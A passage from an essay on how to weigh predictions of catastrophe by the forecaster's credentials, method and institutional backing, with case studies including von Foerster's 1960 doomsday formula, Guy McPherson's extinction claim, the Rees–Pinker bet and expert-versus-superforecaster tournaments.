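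The experts' lead was much smaller on the number of deaths, the question closest to a prediction of disaster. The typical expert expected fewer than half the deaths that occurred, whereas critics of doom predictions expect experts to exaggerate. Forecasters had overestimated deaths from Ebola in 2014. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published forecasts in which four of seven "best case" scenarios predicted more deaths than the epidemic caused.

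The researchers recruited these forecasters through social media. They included 65 statisticians, 19 epidemiologists and one virologist, but were not the country's leading authorities on epidemics. The result shows that broadly relevant training helps. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a British survey from March 2020, supports this. Health workers made better forecasts than other people, but still badly underestimated what was coming.

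Experts on politics have a worse record. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 82,000 forecasts over nearly two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions had three answers, roughly that something would stay the same, go up or go down. The experts did little better than someone who gives each answer one chance in three, and worse than simple rules such as assuming the current trend will continue. About 15 per cent of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not.

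Tetlock also gave the experts questions from outside their speciality, so that a scholar of the Soviet Union might have to forecast events in Canada. On these questions they were well-informed amateurs, yet they did about as well as the specialists. Undergraduates with only a short briefing did clearly worse than either. Having a doctorate, long experience or access to secret information made almost no difference to accuracy. The experts whom the media consulted most did worse than their lesser-known colleagues because they were more overconfident.

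### Esteem among colleagues

In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested whether it would help to grade credentials, ranking a professor above a lecturer and a famous professor above both. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 specialists in medicine, epidemiology, ecology and the control of pests and disease. Some had decades of experience and more than two hundred publications, and others were close to beginners. After brief introductions, the participants privately rated themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer questions in their field. Each then estimated five to ten facts that the organisers could check, discussed the answers with the group, and estimated again.

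People largely agreed about who would do best, even in workshops where most of them had only just met. The correlation between their ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. The ratings rose with years of experience and, less consistently, with publications and degrees. But they were a poor guide to accuracy. Burgman and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the ratings and accuracy in any workshop, before or after the discussion.

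That doesn't prove there is no link. The groups had only 13 to 25 members, and ten questions are too few to measure anyone's accuracy well. In nine of the twelve comparisons, the more esteemed people were at least slightly closer to the truth. Combining the six workshops, with more weight for the larger ones, gives a correlation of about 0.2 between esteem and accuracy. This falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. Even if the correlation is real, esteem would account for only about 4 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

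Accuracy improved in every workshop after people compared their answers, and the group's average answer was generally at least as accurate as that of its most respected member.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a similar exercise about the Great Barrier Reef with 76 people. A participant's title, employer and age made no clear difference to performance. However, the 54 who had published at least one paper or technical report seemed to judge their own uncertainty better than the 22 who had not.

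These studies support using credentials as a threshold. A coder building a base rate could give a forecast some weight if the forecaster had trained or worked in the subject, but has little reason to add more for a professorship, a prize or fame. Testing forecasters and weighting them by their results would be better, but that is impossible for those who have died, such as Camille Flammarion.

### Specialists and superforecasters on extinction

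People could soon check all these forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to compare people with credentials and people with strong track records as forecasters of human extinction. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 80 superforecasters, people chosen for their unusually accurate past forecasts, whatever their field. From June to October they made forecasts alone and then in teams, and competed for prizes for accuracy and persuasive reasoning.

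Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, explained that the organisers hoped to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and arrive at estimates both groups could accept. They mostly didn't. The median expert on AI put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. For extinction from any cause, the figures were 6 and 1 per cent. (The organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left.)

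Relying on the experts gives an estimate of the risk from AI about eight times as high as relying on the superforecasters. Some of the gap may reflect who accepted the invitation, because the experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement already worried about AI.

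Some of the tournament's short-term forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions, on subjects from bioweapons to renewable energy. Overall, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average accuracy would have ranked near the third percentile of the tournament. But individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat a rule that assumes nothing will change, or one that extends the current trend.

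The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, though both groups underestimated its progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across this and three other tests of AI progress, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6 per cent to the actual outcomes, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

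The superforecasters were more accurate about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but they were more accurate only about AI.

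The AI result deserves some caution because all four tests measured much the same thing. A forecaster who underestimated language models in 2022 would have done badly on every one, so the four results are closer to one surprise than to four. The success of the no-change rule also deserves caution, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. Someone who always predicts that nothing will happen looks accurate until an unlikely event occurs.

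When the institute compared participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk, the correlations were all close to zero. People who forecast the next few years well were about as likely to be worried about extinction as those who forecast them badly. If the most accurate participants had agreed about extinction, their view might have been a good one to adopt. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

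### When experience improves judgement

Experience makes some experts very good at their work, but makes others more confident without making them better. In *Competence in Experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau compared the professions that researchers had studied. Weather forecasters, livestock judges, chess masters, test pilots and astronomers judged well, while psychiatrists, parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts judged poorly. Shanteau attributed the difference largely to their tasks. The good judges mostly dealt with similar cases repeatedly, learnt quickly whether they had been right, and could break a problem into parts. The poor judges more often had to predict human behaviour in dissimilar cases, and learnt the outcome late or never.

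Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a similar conclusion from opposite starting points. Klein had studied fire commanders who could sense that a building was about to collapse. Kahneman, as a young officer in the Israeli army, had helped assess recruits by methods that predicted almost nothing about their later performance. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that two conditions must hold before anyone should trust an expert's intuition, however confident the expert feels. The environment must be regular enough for some signs to predict outcomes reliably, and the expert must have had long practice at learning those signs, with quick and clear feedback.

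Forecasts of human extinction meet neither condition. Nobody has seen our species die out, so nobody could learn which signs come first. Forecasters get no feedback if they are right, and they learn little from being wrong unless they gave a date. Even then, they may decide, as William Miller's followers did, that only the arithmetic was wrong.

Some parts of an extinction forecast can still rest on well-tested expertise, even though human extinction has never happened. Astronomers have predicted the paths of many thousands of asteroids and can soon check whether each one is where they predicted. An asteroid on course to hit the Earth obeys the same laws as the rest, so their skill applies to it. But the number of people who would survive the impact depends on smoke, harvests and governments, which astronomers have no practice predicting.

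### A professor outside his field

When a claim crosses several subjects, as the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet did, a coder has to decide whose credentials are relevant. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne defined trespassers as experts who pass judgement in a field where they lack the evidence or skills to judge well. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and later promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for disease. Ballantyne noted that many questions belong to more than one field, so experts can easily trespass without noticing. He thought that experts who realised this should usually become less confident.

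Guy McPherson, an emeritus professor of natural resources and ecology at the University of Arizona, is close to the case that critics hoped to find in Flammarion. He predicted that climate change would kill everyone by a fairly definite date. Issues & Insights (2026), an American opinion site, quotes him as saying in a New Zealand television interview, "I can't imagine there will be a human on the planet in 10 years". McPherson's column *Born in Captivity* (2016), which reprints the interview, gives the broadcast date as 24 November 2016.

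McPherson's ten-year deadline, counted from the broadcast, is 24 November 2026, eleven days after the date in von Foerster's paper. As of early October 2026, it has not quite passed. But he has already been wrong about something almost as drastic. In 2018 he told the programme's successor that most people would be dead before his 2026 date (Newshub, *Scientists secretly believe we're all going to die soon*, 2018), yet more than eight billion people are still alive.

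Guy McPherson argued that temperatures would rise too fast for plants to adapt, the grain harvest would fail, and people would starve as civilisation collapsed. New Zealand journalists asked James Renwick, a climate scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, for his opinion. In *Guy McPherson and the end of humanity (not)*, Renwick called the situation dire but said that humans would not go extinct in ten years.

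A viewer who knew no climate science had to choose between two professors. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) suggests five kinds of evidence a novice can use in this situation: each expert's arguments, agreement from other experts, reputation among qualified people, interests and biases, and past record.

The viewer could begin with the arguments. They couldn't check the physics, but Goldman thought a novice could sometimes judge who answers objections better. Renwick objected that McPherson had exaggerated some key figures by as much as ten times. In the 2018 interview McPherson said that he was presenting evidence and that people called him names, which doesn't answer Renwick's objection. He may have answered it elsewhere, and a short television interview favours whoever thinks faster.

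The opinion of other experts counted heavily against McPherson. Newshub found little sign of support for him among scientists. He replied that several did not disagree with him but feared for their jobs if they said so in public. A novice has no way to count supporters who stay silent. Goldman also argued that agreement adds little if the people who agree are just following a leader, so a survey of a prophet's elders would not impress Briggs. Climate scientists at many universities who had examined the evidence for themselves would be a better guide.

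Qualifications might have misled the viewer, since both men were professors of subjects that sounded relevant. They had some influence even on Renwick, who knew little about McPherson when the broadcaster first called but understood him to be a knowledgeable biologist whom nobody should dismiss lightly. After looking into the claims, Renwick still thought McPherson knew a great deal about ecology but found serious problems with his understanding of atmospheric physics.

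Comparing McPherson's and Renwick's interests helped less, because either could accuse the other of bias. McPherson had a book and a lecture tour, and Renwick worked in a field that depends on public concern about the climate.

McPherson's record should have worried the viewer even in 2016. The NZ Herald pointed out that he had previously expected extinction around 2030. According to an undated Pacific Media Centre report on another of his New Zealand talks, he expected it within 40 years. His certainty has varied as well as his dates. Some years after the interview, The Georgia Straight's *Climate Cassandra Guy McPherson makes a case* reported that he thought it possible that humans would go extinct within the decade. By then he seems to have been making a weaker claim, which a coder should record separately.

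A filter that accepts any professor of natural science would keep McPherson's prediction, but one that requires training in climate physics would remove it. Choosing the narrower filter because it seems to give a better result in this case would be special pleading, and McPherson could fairly reply that an ecologist knows more than a physicist about whether plants would survive. A safer rule is to find the step in the argument that does most to make the claim extreme, and require credentials in the field that step belongs to. McPherson's whole timetable depended on how fast the planet would warm, which was outside his field.

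### A bet between two outsiders

Martin Rees has much grander credentials than McPherson, but his forecast was further from his own field. A cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, he was Britain's Astronomer Royal when he bet that bioterrorism or a biotechnology accident would cause a million casualties within six months, in a single event beginning by the end of 2020. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, an article he wrote with Pinker, Rees (2021) described himself as a non-expert who had first written about such dangers in 2002. He found that some colleagues who knew more about the subject thought a catastrophe more likely than he did.

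The psychologist Steven Pinker took the bet in 2017, for $400 to charity. He was not an expert on viruses either. One of his reasons was that predictions of doom are easy to make and have all proved false, an argument critics now make about AI. He added that very few people want to cause senseless destruction, and that fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a deadly virus.

Covid-19 then killed far more people than the bet required. Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most scientists thought the virus had passed to humans from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. The two men agreed that the evidence was not good enough and postponed the decision.

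Under the rule they chose in 2022, Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of eleven named public health agencies had stated that Covid more likely than not began with a laboratory leak. Shortly before the deadline, the science writer Matt Ridley went through the eleven in *Wuhan wager*. He found that most had expressed no view and concluded that none was going to. Ridley favours the leak theory and has co-written a book on it, but his complaint about the rule is fair whatever the origin of the virus, because the rule tested what agencies were willing to announce.

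No such pair of statements came. Metaculus (2020), a forecasting website whose criterion he and Rees had adopted, resolved the matching question as "No", so Pinker won. Pinker (2024) wrote in *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, that a bet needs a fixed criterion and a deadline, and that winning this one had not resolved the scientific question. He had told Ridley that he would put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6. Rees also thought the odds had shifted towards a leak. Fortune (2024) reported that December that scientists and governments remained divided.

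If the virus did come from a laboratory, Rees was right, and a strict test of credentials would exclude a correct warning from the reference class even though better-qualified people shared his fear. In such a case, a coder should check whether a specialist made the same claim before excluding the warning.

If Rees's warning is kept, it needs a score. It scores 0 under the bettors' rule but would score 0.6 under Pinker's own estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that the reference class contains ten other warnings, two of which came true. Adding Rees's warning gives a base rate of 18 per cent under the rule and 24 per cent under Pinker's estimate, and proof of a leak would raise it to 27 per cent. Excluding Rees for lack of credentials gives 20 per cent.

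## Deciding how far the method of reasoning should count

In January 2026, Cyprus Mail's *All the usual culprits prophesying disaster with AI putting its oar in* listed disasters people had predicted for the coming year, including an asteroid that a religious group expected, Guy McPherson's deadline and Heinz von Foerster's date. It also mentioned *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study that used a computer model to argue that continued growth would lead the world economy to collapse within about a century.

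Sorting these four by credentials would separate the religious group from the rest. Sorting by method of reasoning would also separate the other three from one another, since von Foerster extended a curve, the 1972 team simulated causes and effects, and McPherson built a chain of argument on other people's research. A coder can often see the method in the claim itself, without knowing who made it or how it turned out. But by Salmon's condition, the method should count only if some methods have led to more accurate forecasts than others.

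### What each method lets others check

The methods differ in how much anyone can check before the predicted date. This table runs from the least to the most.

| Method | What others can check in advance | Results of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Revelation | Whether the same person's earlier revelations came true | Dated ones about the end of the world have all failed |
| Numbers in scripture | The arithmetic | Readers get different dates from the same verses |
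| Unaided expert judgement | The expert's record on similar questions | Good where experts get quick feedback, poor elsewhere |
| Omens and alignments | Whether earlier omens of the same kind came before disasters | No link |
| Curve extension | How well the curve fits past data and each new measurement | Often good for a while |
| Causal model with separately tested parts | Each cause on its own, as well as the overall fit | Good where people really have tested the parts |

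Readers can check little of the reasoning in the second row, as William Miller's prediction shows. He took the 2,300 days in the Book of Daniel as years, counted from 457 BC and arrived at about 1843. A reader can redo the sum but can't confirm by any measurement that a day in Daniel stands for a year.

Omens are easier to test than prophecies. Jupiter and Saturn meet in the sky about every twenty years, so an astrologer who links their meetings with catastrophe gives critics dozens of past cases to look up. Those cases show no link, so being easier to test doesn't make astrologers more accurate than prophets. A coder should therefore record both how much of a method others can check and what the checks found.

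It is hard to decide how much expert judgement should count. When experts can't explain how they reached a number, others can only check their record. Where a simple formula is available, it usually does at least as well. In 2000 the psychologist William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared professionals' judgements with formulas, on matters such as medical diagnosis and whether a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and the professionals were clearly more accurate in only a small minority of the studies. But most of those formulas were based on many past cases with known outcomes, which nobody has for the end of humanity.

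### Popper on prediction and prophecy

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a reason to expect more from causal models than from the other methods. In a 1948 lecture, *Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences*, he pointed out that ordinary scientific predictions are conditional. For example, water in a kettle will boil if you heat it enough, and a black market will develop if a government fixes prices during a shortage and doesn't punish offenders.

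Scientists can also make unconditional predictions, but they must support them by combining a conditional prediction with evidence that its condition is met. For example, a doctor can predict that a patient will develop a rash by diagnosing scarlet fever and knowing that people with scarlet fever develop one. Popper called unconditional predictions without such support prophecies. He added that a prophecy might rest on a dream and still come true by accident.

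Popper thought scientists could make long-range unconditional predictions only about systems that are isolated, stable and repetitive. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because empty space protects the solar system from outside interference. Human society has no such protection, and people keep changing it. His main target was the Marxist belief that history was heading for a revolution, but the argument applies equally to anyone who gives a date for the end of civilisation.

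Stating a condition does not by itself make a prediction scientific. According to the subtitle of von Foerster's paper, the population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown". The condition is only that the trend will continue, with no cause for it. Popper had already argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that a trend is not a law and that nobody can base a scientific prediction on a trend alone. His example was population growth, which he said might follow a trend for thousands of years and then change within a decade.

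### A formula for infinite population

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) began with the usual view among biologists that crowding slows growth. Crowded animals compete for food, and predators find them more easily. A population limited this way grows quickly, then slows and levels off, as fruit flies do in milk bottles.

The three researchers, who worked in the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, argued that people are different because they can communicate. People form coalitions, until a whole population is like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then cope better with nature and grow faster. In symbols, if N is the number of people,

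dN/dt = a × N, where a = a₀ × N^(1/k).

Here a is the growth rate, a₀ is a constant, and k controls how strongly the growth rate depends on population size. If k is very large, the growth rate hardly changes as the population grows, and each doubling takes about the same time. If k is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the population does. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

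They fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. The typical error was about 7 per cent. As t approaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction shrinks to nothing and N goes to infinity. With one year left, the formula gives 179 billion people.

The next table compares the formula with the United Nations' current estimates for the middle of each year. The last column gives the growth rate needed to stay on the curve, which is 0.99 divided by the number of years left.

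| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 3.0% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 15.5% |

For thirty years the curve seemed accurate or, if anything, too low. The mathematician James Serrin asked in *Science* in 1975 whether doomsday was on target. In 1987 the journal published an article by Stuart Umpleby, a former student of von Foerster's, subtitled "Still Ahead of Schedule" (listed with the rest of the debate in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*). Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the formula was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many of the demographers'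 projections.

But the exact match in 1993 is misleading, because the population and the curve were only crossing. The world's growth rate had peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 per cent a year and then fallen. The population was above the curve in 1975, and by 1993 the curve had caught up with it. To stay on the curve, the population would have had to grow by 3 per cent that year, but it grew by about half that. Anyone who compared growth rates instead of totals could have seen the mismatch more than a decade earlier. This also explains why writers disagree about when the formula failed. IBTimes UK dates the failure to about 1993, when the total began to fall behind. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, dates it to 1961, close to when growth stopped speeding up.

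### Why the formula was not a causal model

Von Foerster's paper appeared in *Science* and contained an equation and a theory about cooperation, so a hurried coder might classify it as a causal model. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) gave a similar impression when it contrasted a mystic who has had a shattering revelation with von Foerster, who had reached his conclusion through "earnest and scholarly equations".

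But the equation did little to test the theory. The researchers had proposed that the growth rate depends only weakly on population size, which requires 1/k to be small. The fitted value was about 1.01, which is not small, since it means that doubling the population slightly more than doubles the growth rate. Smith and Moore set this as an exercise for mathematics students, who have to work out the power from the data and say whether it is small.

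The researchers also said that their formula would describe the data adequately even without the reasoning about coalitions, so the good fit was not evidence for that reasoning. If people were no better at cooperating in large numbers than in small ones, the curve would have fitted the same 24 points equally well.

The data also did not point firmly to one date. The researchers gave a margin of error of 5.5 years either way and noted that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years. But a margin calculated from the fit covers only uncertainty within the chosen equation. *End of the world in 2026?*, a physics blog post with an interactive version of the model, reports that a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well if k is 1.17.

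The equation's most serious omission was a biological limit on growth. If every woman of childbearing age had a baby every year, the world's population would grow by roughly a quarter a year, but the curve requires faster growth than that from late 2022. The researchers knew how long a pregnancy lasts, but their equation didn't account for it. Alexander similarly argues that people can multiply only so fast, even with unlimited resources. He adds that the curve also failed because couples in the twentieth century began to have fewer children than they could feed.

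In Alexander's retelling, a causal version of the theory is that more people make more inventions, which feed more people. The economist Michael Kremer tested part of this idea in 1993. Rising seas cut several regions off from one another about 12,000 years ago. If larger populations invent more, the largest regions should have had the most advanced technology when European explorers reached them. They did, with Eurasia and Africa first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The comparison covers only about five regions, which differed in more than size, but it provides evidence about the cause that fitting a curve to the world total could not.

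A more plausible curve would not have solved the problem. In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the mathematician Lowell Reed fitted a curve that levels off to the population of the United States and put its limit at about 197 million. The country passed that in the 1960s and kept growing. Their conclusion was much less absurd than an infinite population, but they had no better grounds for assuming the trend would keep its shape.

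### The demographers and the joke

*Science* printed two batches of letters about the paper in 1961. Ansley Coale, a leading demographer, was among those who wrote in. IBTimes UK reports that mathematicians and demographers attacked the equation's assumptions and complained that it didn't account enough for practical limits on population growth.

Demographers instead divided a population by age and sex, applied birth and death rates to each group, and assumed how those rates would change. A critic can dispute each of those rates separately. The method produced poor forecasts in the 1940s, when demographers underestimated how fast death rates would fall. But a United Nations report of 1958, two years before *Doomsday*, gave a middle estimate of about 6.3 billion people for the year 2000. The actual figure was about 6.2 billion, and the doomsday formula gives 7.0 billion.

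Von Foerster's group replied to its critics more than once, and the title of its last reply, in 1962, contrasts "projections" with "forecasts". Demographers use "projection" for a calculation of what would follow from stated assumptions, and "forecast" for a claim about what will happen. The distinction is useful, but it can also make a claim impossible to refute. If *Doomsday* was only a projection, neither its good agreement in the 1970s and 1980s nor its failure in the 1990s counts for or against it.

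People have never agreed on how seriously von Foerster meant the date. Science News's *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) stated the prediction as fact in its headline two weeks after the paper appeared. That same month, TIME said he did not really believe it and was using the equation to get attention for birth control. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026), which covers a conference held in Vienna on the predicted date, still says he calculated that a crunch was inevitable.

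TIME seems to be right about the date. The thirteenth of November was von Foerster's birthday, and a formula with an error of more than five years can't identify a particular Friday. The University of Illinois Alumni Association's *The magician of BCL* calls the formula tongue-in-cheek. It quotes Umpleby, who compared von Foerster's style to pulling a rabbit out of a hat. Von Foerster had performed magic when he was young. According to iefimerida's *Τελειώνει ο κόσμος στις 13 Νοεμβρίου 2026;* (2026), a Greek news report, the historian Alan MacEachern also sees him as a conjuror, who wrapped an ordinary scientific argument in a startling title and conclusion.

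A coder still has to decide what the paper claimed, and it contains at least three claims. The first is the date, which was wrong but which the researchers probably never believed. The second is that growth could not continue as before without ending in disaster, which was true but could be shown without a date. The third is that people would not starve, because technology had always kept up with population and would do so for at least three more generations. The researchers wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" instead. So far, the prediction that people would not starve has held up better than contemporary forecasts of mass starvation.

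They proposed cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, and it has since fallen by slightly more than that. A social media post reprinted in Ta Nea's *«Ημέρα της Κρίσεως» η 13η Νοεμβρίου 2026* (2026) calls the paper a forecast that helped prove itself wrong, but offers no evidence that the paper influenced how many children people had. For a base rate, it is safest to score the paper as a failed date with very low stated certainty. Its method should be recorded as curve extension, whatever the researchers intended.

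### Climate projections

Qubit's *A mai napra jósolták a világvégét 66 évvel ezelőtt* (2026), a Hungarian podcast page published on the predicted day, notes that the climate theories of von Foerster's time have held up fairly well. They make a good comparison with his prediction because they also involve equations, long time spans and a warning.

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections of the Earth's average surface temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with what happened after each was published. Ten matched the observations within the uncertainty. The median projection scored about 0.7 on a scale where 0 means no better than assuming the temperature will stay the same and 1 means a perfect match.

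A climate projection can be wrong because the model misrepresents how the climate responds to greenhouse gases, or because people emit more or less than the modellers assumed. Hausfather and colleagues separated these two sources of error by looking at how much warming each model produced for a given change in the balance between energy reaching and leaving the Earth. By that measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations. The physicist James Hansen's middle scenario from 1988, for example, had too much warming, largely because he assumed people would release more methane and ozone-damaging gases than they did. His model's response to a given amount of gas was about right.

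Hansen's prediction was conditional, in Popper's terms, and it held even though its condition was not met. A coder who scored only the temperature forecast in his middle scenario would call it a false alarm and learn nothing about whether the physics was sound.

The world has warmed along a nearly straight line since the 1970s, so extending that line might have worked as well as the later climate projections. The same method would not have matched the earliest ones. In 1970 the average temperature had been flat or falling slightly for about thirty years, so anyone extending that trend would have predicted no warming. The modellers predicted a change of direction because physicists had measured how carbon dioxide absorbs heat and how fast it was building up in the air.

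The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in June 1991 provided a separate test. Soon afterward, Hansen's group predicted that the volcano's haze would cool the Earth by about half a degree Celsius before temperatures recovered. The cooling came in 1992 and was close to that size. A failed prediction would have revealed a fault in the model well before its long-range projections could be checked.

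These results are about temperature, and no atmospheric model had tested McPherson's further steps about harvests and the collapse of society. A coder should grade each step separately and give the conclusion no higher grade than the weakest step it depends on.

Computer models of whole societies show why naming causes is not enough. In *Understanding World Models*, the demographer Keyfitz (1977) compared models of the same world whose results ranged from economic collapse and mass starvation to prosperity for two or three times as many people. All of the models connected causes to effects, but they could not all be right. When models built in the same way disagree that much, the evidence has not established how strong the causes are. *Can Theory Improve Population Forecasts?*, a working paper from 1982, illustrates the difficulty for birth rates alone. Its headings include education, city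 life, income equality, prosperity and several other influences, and a modeller would need to know how strong each one is.

### Forecasts about AI, sorted by method

Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh applied a similar classification to forecasts about artificial intelligence in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). Most of these forecasts were about what machines would be able to do, and few were about doom. The researchers distinguished six methods: causal models, non-causal models such as an extended trend, the outside view (reasoning from a reference class), philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement.

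A collection of forecasts made between 1950 and 2012 includes 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell between 15 and 25 years after the forecast. The experts disagreed widely, and their dates followed much the same pattern as those of non-experts and those of forecasts that had already failed. Most of the dates seem to have come from judgement alone. If the experts had found a way to tell when human-level AI will arrive, their dates should not have the same spread as those of people who had not.

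The researchers also examined five famous cases in detail. One was a set of forecasts for 2009 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil published in 1999, many of which extended trends in computing power. Volunteers rated a little over 40 per cent of them as true or mostly true, while Kurzweil's own count was 86 per cent. The researchers still found the lower figure impressive for forecasts of technology ten years ahead. They were also impressed by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in 1965 that AI research would soon run into serious obstacles. Although he had no model, he was nearer the truth than many of the field's leading experts.

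Armstrong and colleagues concluded that models are better than expert judgement and that forecasters of every kind should be less certain. Their evidence against judgement is stronger than their evidence for models. They chose the five cases for their fame, and one of the better forecasters in those cases was a philosopher arguing from general principles. They also could not compare success rates for the 95 predicted dates for human-level AI, since each date had either passed without it or not yet arrived.

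### Judging a method in hindsight

Qubit points out that von Foerster's curve seemed quite realistic at the time, and mathematicians were still checking its progress fifteen years later, though its flaws are obvious now. If coders rate a method as bad because its forecast failed, the outcome has influenced the rating, and the ratings will appear to predict accuracy when they don't.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 how strong this effect is. He gave people an account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and told some of them how it had ended. Those people rated the outcome they were told as more likely than the others did, and they mostly didn't notice that knowing it had influenced them. Warning coders about hindsight is therefore unlikely to be enough.

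It is safer to ask questions that a coder can answer from documents written before the predicted date:

1. Does the forecaster name a cause, or only a pattern?
2. Had anyone tested that cause in other cases?
3. Would the forecast change if the cause were weaker, and by how much?
4. What could have shown the forecaster to be wrong before the date?

A reader in November 1960 could have answered all four questions for *Doomsday*. The paper named a cause but had not tested it anywhere else, and it stated that the formula did not need that cause. The annual population figures could show the paper to be wrong. Those answers make it a case of curve extension, even though the population total did not fall behind the formula for thirty years.

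The questions also have to give the same answers for a successful forecast as for a failed one made by a similar method. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore plotted the number of components on a computer chip, found that it had doubled about every year since 1959, and extended the line for ten more years. The trend continued for decades, though the doubling slowed. Moore had some economic reasons for expecting it to continue, but his forecast was still largely an extended line, and it rested on about six years of data, while von Foerster had nearly two thousand. A coder who grades Moore's method much higher than von Foerster's is probably judging it by the outcome.

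## Deciding how far institutional backing should count

Only two entries on the encyclopedia's list had support from a scientific journal or from governments. *Science* printed von Foerster's paper, and governments spent heavily on repairing computers before the year 2000. These are very different kinds of support. Referees can recommend printing a paper whose forecast they don't believe, and a government can pay to guard against an event its advisers think unlikely. A coder who writes only "institutional backing: yes" beside both entries doesn't record what kind of support each had or how likely the institution thought the forecast was.

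| Kind of backing | What people check | What they may not check |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review of one paper | A few specialists look for errors before publication | Whether other specialists agree |
| Survey of the literature | Someone counts the papers on each side | Whether the papers share a mistake |
| Official assessment | A panel reads the evidence and agrees on a text | Whether the panel's employer wants a particular answer |
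| Signed statement | Each signatory agrees with a short text | The evidence itself, in many cases |
| Government action | Officials decide whether acting is worth the cost | Whether the danger is likely |

Famous scientists can sign a statement without examining its claims closely. In 1992 some 1,700 scientists, including most of the living Nobel laureates in the sciences, signed the *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity*, which covered the air, the oceans, soil, forests and vanishing species. Their signatures show that the worry was widespread among scientists. But few can have worked on more than one of those subjects, and a list of signatories doesn't show how many people declined to sign. Open letters about AI have the same weaknesses.

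### Global cooling in the journals

Critics of climate science often claim that scientists in the 1970s agreed an ice age was coming. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's list of failed predictions includes several newspaper stories saying so. If the claim were true, a whole field would have backed a false alarm.

Peterson, Connolley and Fleck tested it in *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (2008) by searching journal archives for papers from 1965 to 1979 about where temperatures were heading over the next decades to a century, or about what would raise or lower them. They counted a paper as neutral if it predicted no change, discussed both warming and cooling influences without choosing between them, or concluded that too little was known to make a prediction. The last row below uses their list of papers but stops at the end of 1974, shortly before *Newsweek* ran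 the best-known article on cooling.

| | Cooling | Neutral | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 1965–1979 | 7 | 20 | 44 |
| Citations of those papers up to 1983 | 325 | 424 | 2,043 |
| Papers, 1965–1974 only | 5 | 10 | 13 |

Someone could dispute the sorting, since a paper that only calculated the effect of doubling carbon dioxide counts as a warming paper even if it forecast nothing. But moving all twenty neutral papers into the cooling column would still leave warming ahead by 44 to 27. The last row, though, shows that fewer than half the papers pointed to warming at the start of 1975, so a careful reader then would have found no agreement yet, and certainly none on an ice age.

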